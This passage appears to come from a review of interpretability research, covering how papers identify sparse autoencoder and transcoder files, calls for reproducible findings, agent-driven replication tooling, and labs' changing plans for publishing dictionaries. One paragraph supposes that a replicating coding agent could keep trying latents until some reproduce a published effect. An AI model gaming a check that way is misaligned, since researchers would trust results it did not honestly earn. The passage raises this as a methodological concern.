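| Results with a second dictionary, and the matching rule | Readers need to know whether the finding depends on one dictionary, and a loose rule can make agreement look better |

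Some papers give precise file names. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies Gemma Scope's SAEs by the names that the SAELens library uses to load them. There was no standard choice for the transcoders, so the paper's appendix lists the file for each layer. The layer 0 file has an average of 115 active latents and the layer 7 file has 70, so "the 16K transcoder" would not have identified either file. Vafaii and colleagues give the release and file path for the Gemma Scope SAEs they used, along with the seeds and training checkpoint for their own.

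Several groups recommend parts of this list. Li suggests reporting how many matched latents have the same effect on the model's output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. Shabalin and Piotrowski want evaluations to focus on latents that reappear across seeds and match the model's own computation. Song and colleagues want consistency between runs to be a standard measure of quality. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the field.

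New tools make some of these checks easier. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes MechInterp-Replication, a project by Zach Goldfine that helps AI coding agents repeat a published study on another model. The user names a paper and a model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results to a shared collection. Goldfine first used it on six open models, in a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts. Neuronpedia plans to list replications made this way in its new directory of interpretability research.

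The project was still in beta in April 2026, and its contributors had not yet compared its results with replications done by hand. An agent free to choose latents could also keep trying different ones until some reproduce the published effect. Fixing the latent numbers and the criteria for success beforehand would prevent this.

Lin and colleagues also describe a website that shows two Neuronpedia latents side by side and an update to the circuit-tracer library. The update lets the library load TopK transcoders and latents stored on the user's own computer, which makes it easier to repeat an attribution graph with a second dictionary.

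### Who will publish the next dictionaries?

Two of the organisations that did most to develop and share these methods have changed their priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. Anthropic never released its dictionaries for Claude, but its fellows programme published transcoders for several open models, so outsiders would lose most if that programme made the same change.

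In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks later, but work on it had begun well before the announcement, so its release is little evidence of whether there will be a third set. In the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about basic research into new kinds of SAE than about using SAEs for practical tasks.

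Other groups are still publishing dictionaries. Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen-Scope in 2026, and researchers at Meta published a set of TopK transcoders. OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, has released dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B that cover attention as well as MLPs. Draye and colleagues plan to publish CLTs for larger models. Goodfire's plans are harder to predict. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

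Researchers are also starting to share other tools this way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts that a model represents before it answers. They released the code and the lenses, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The method sorts activations into clusters and learns how much weight to give each one, so its users also need to know whether a second fit would give the same readings.
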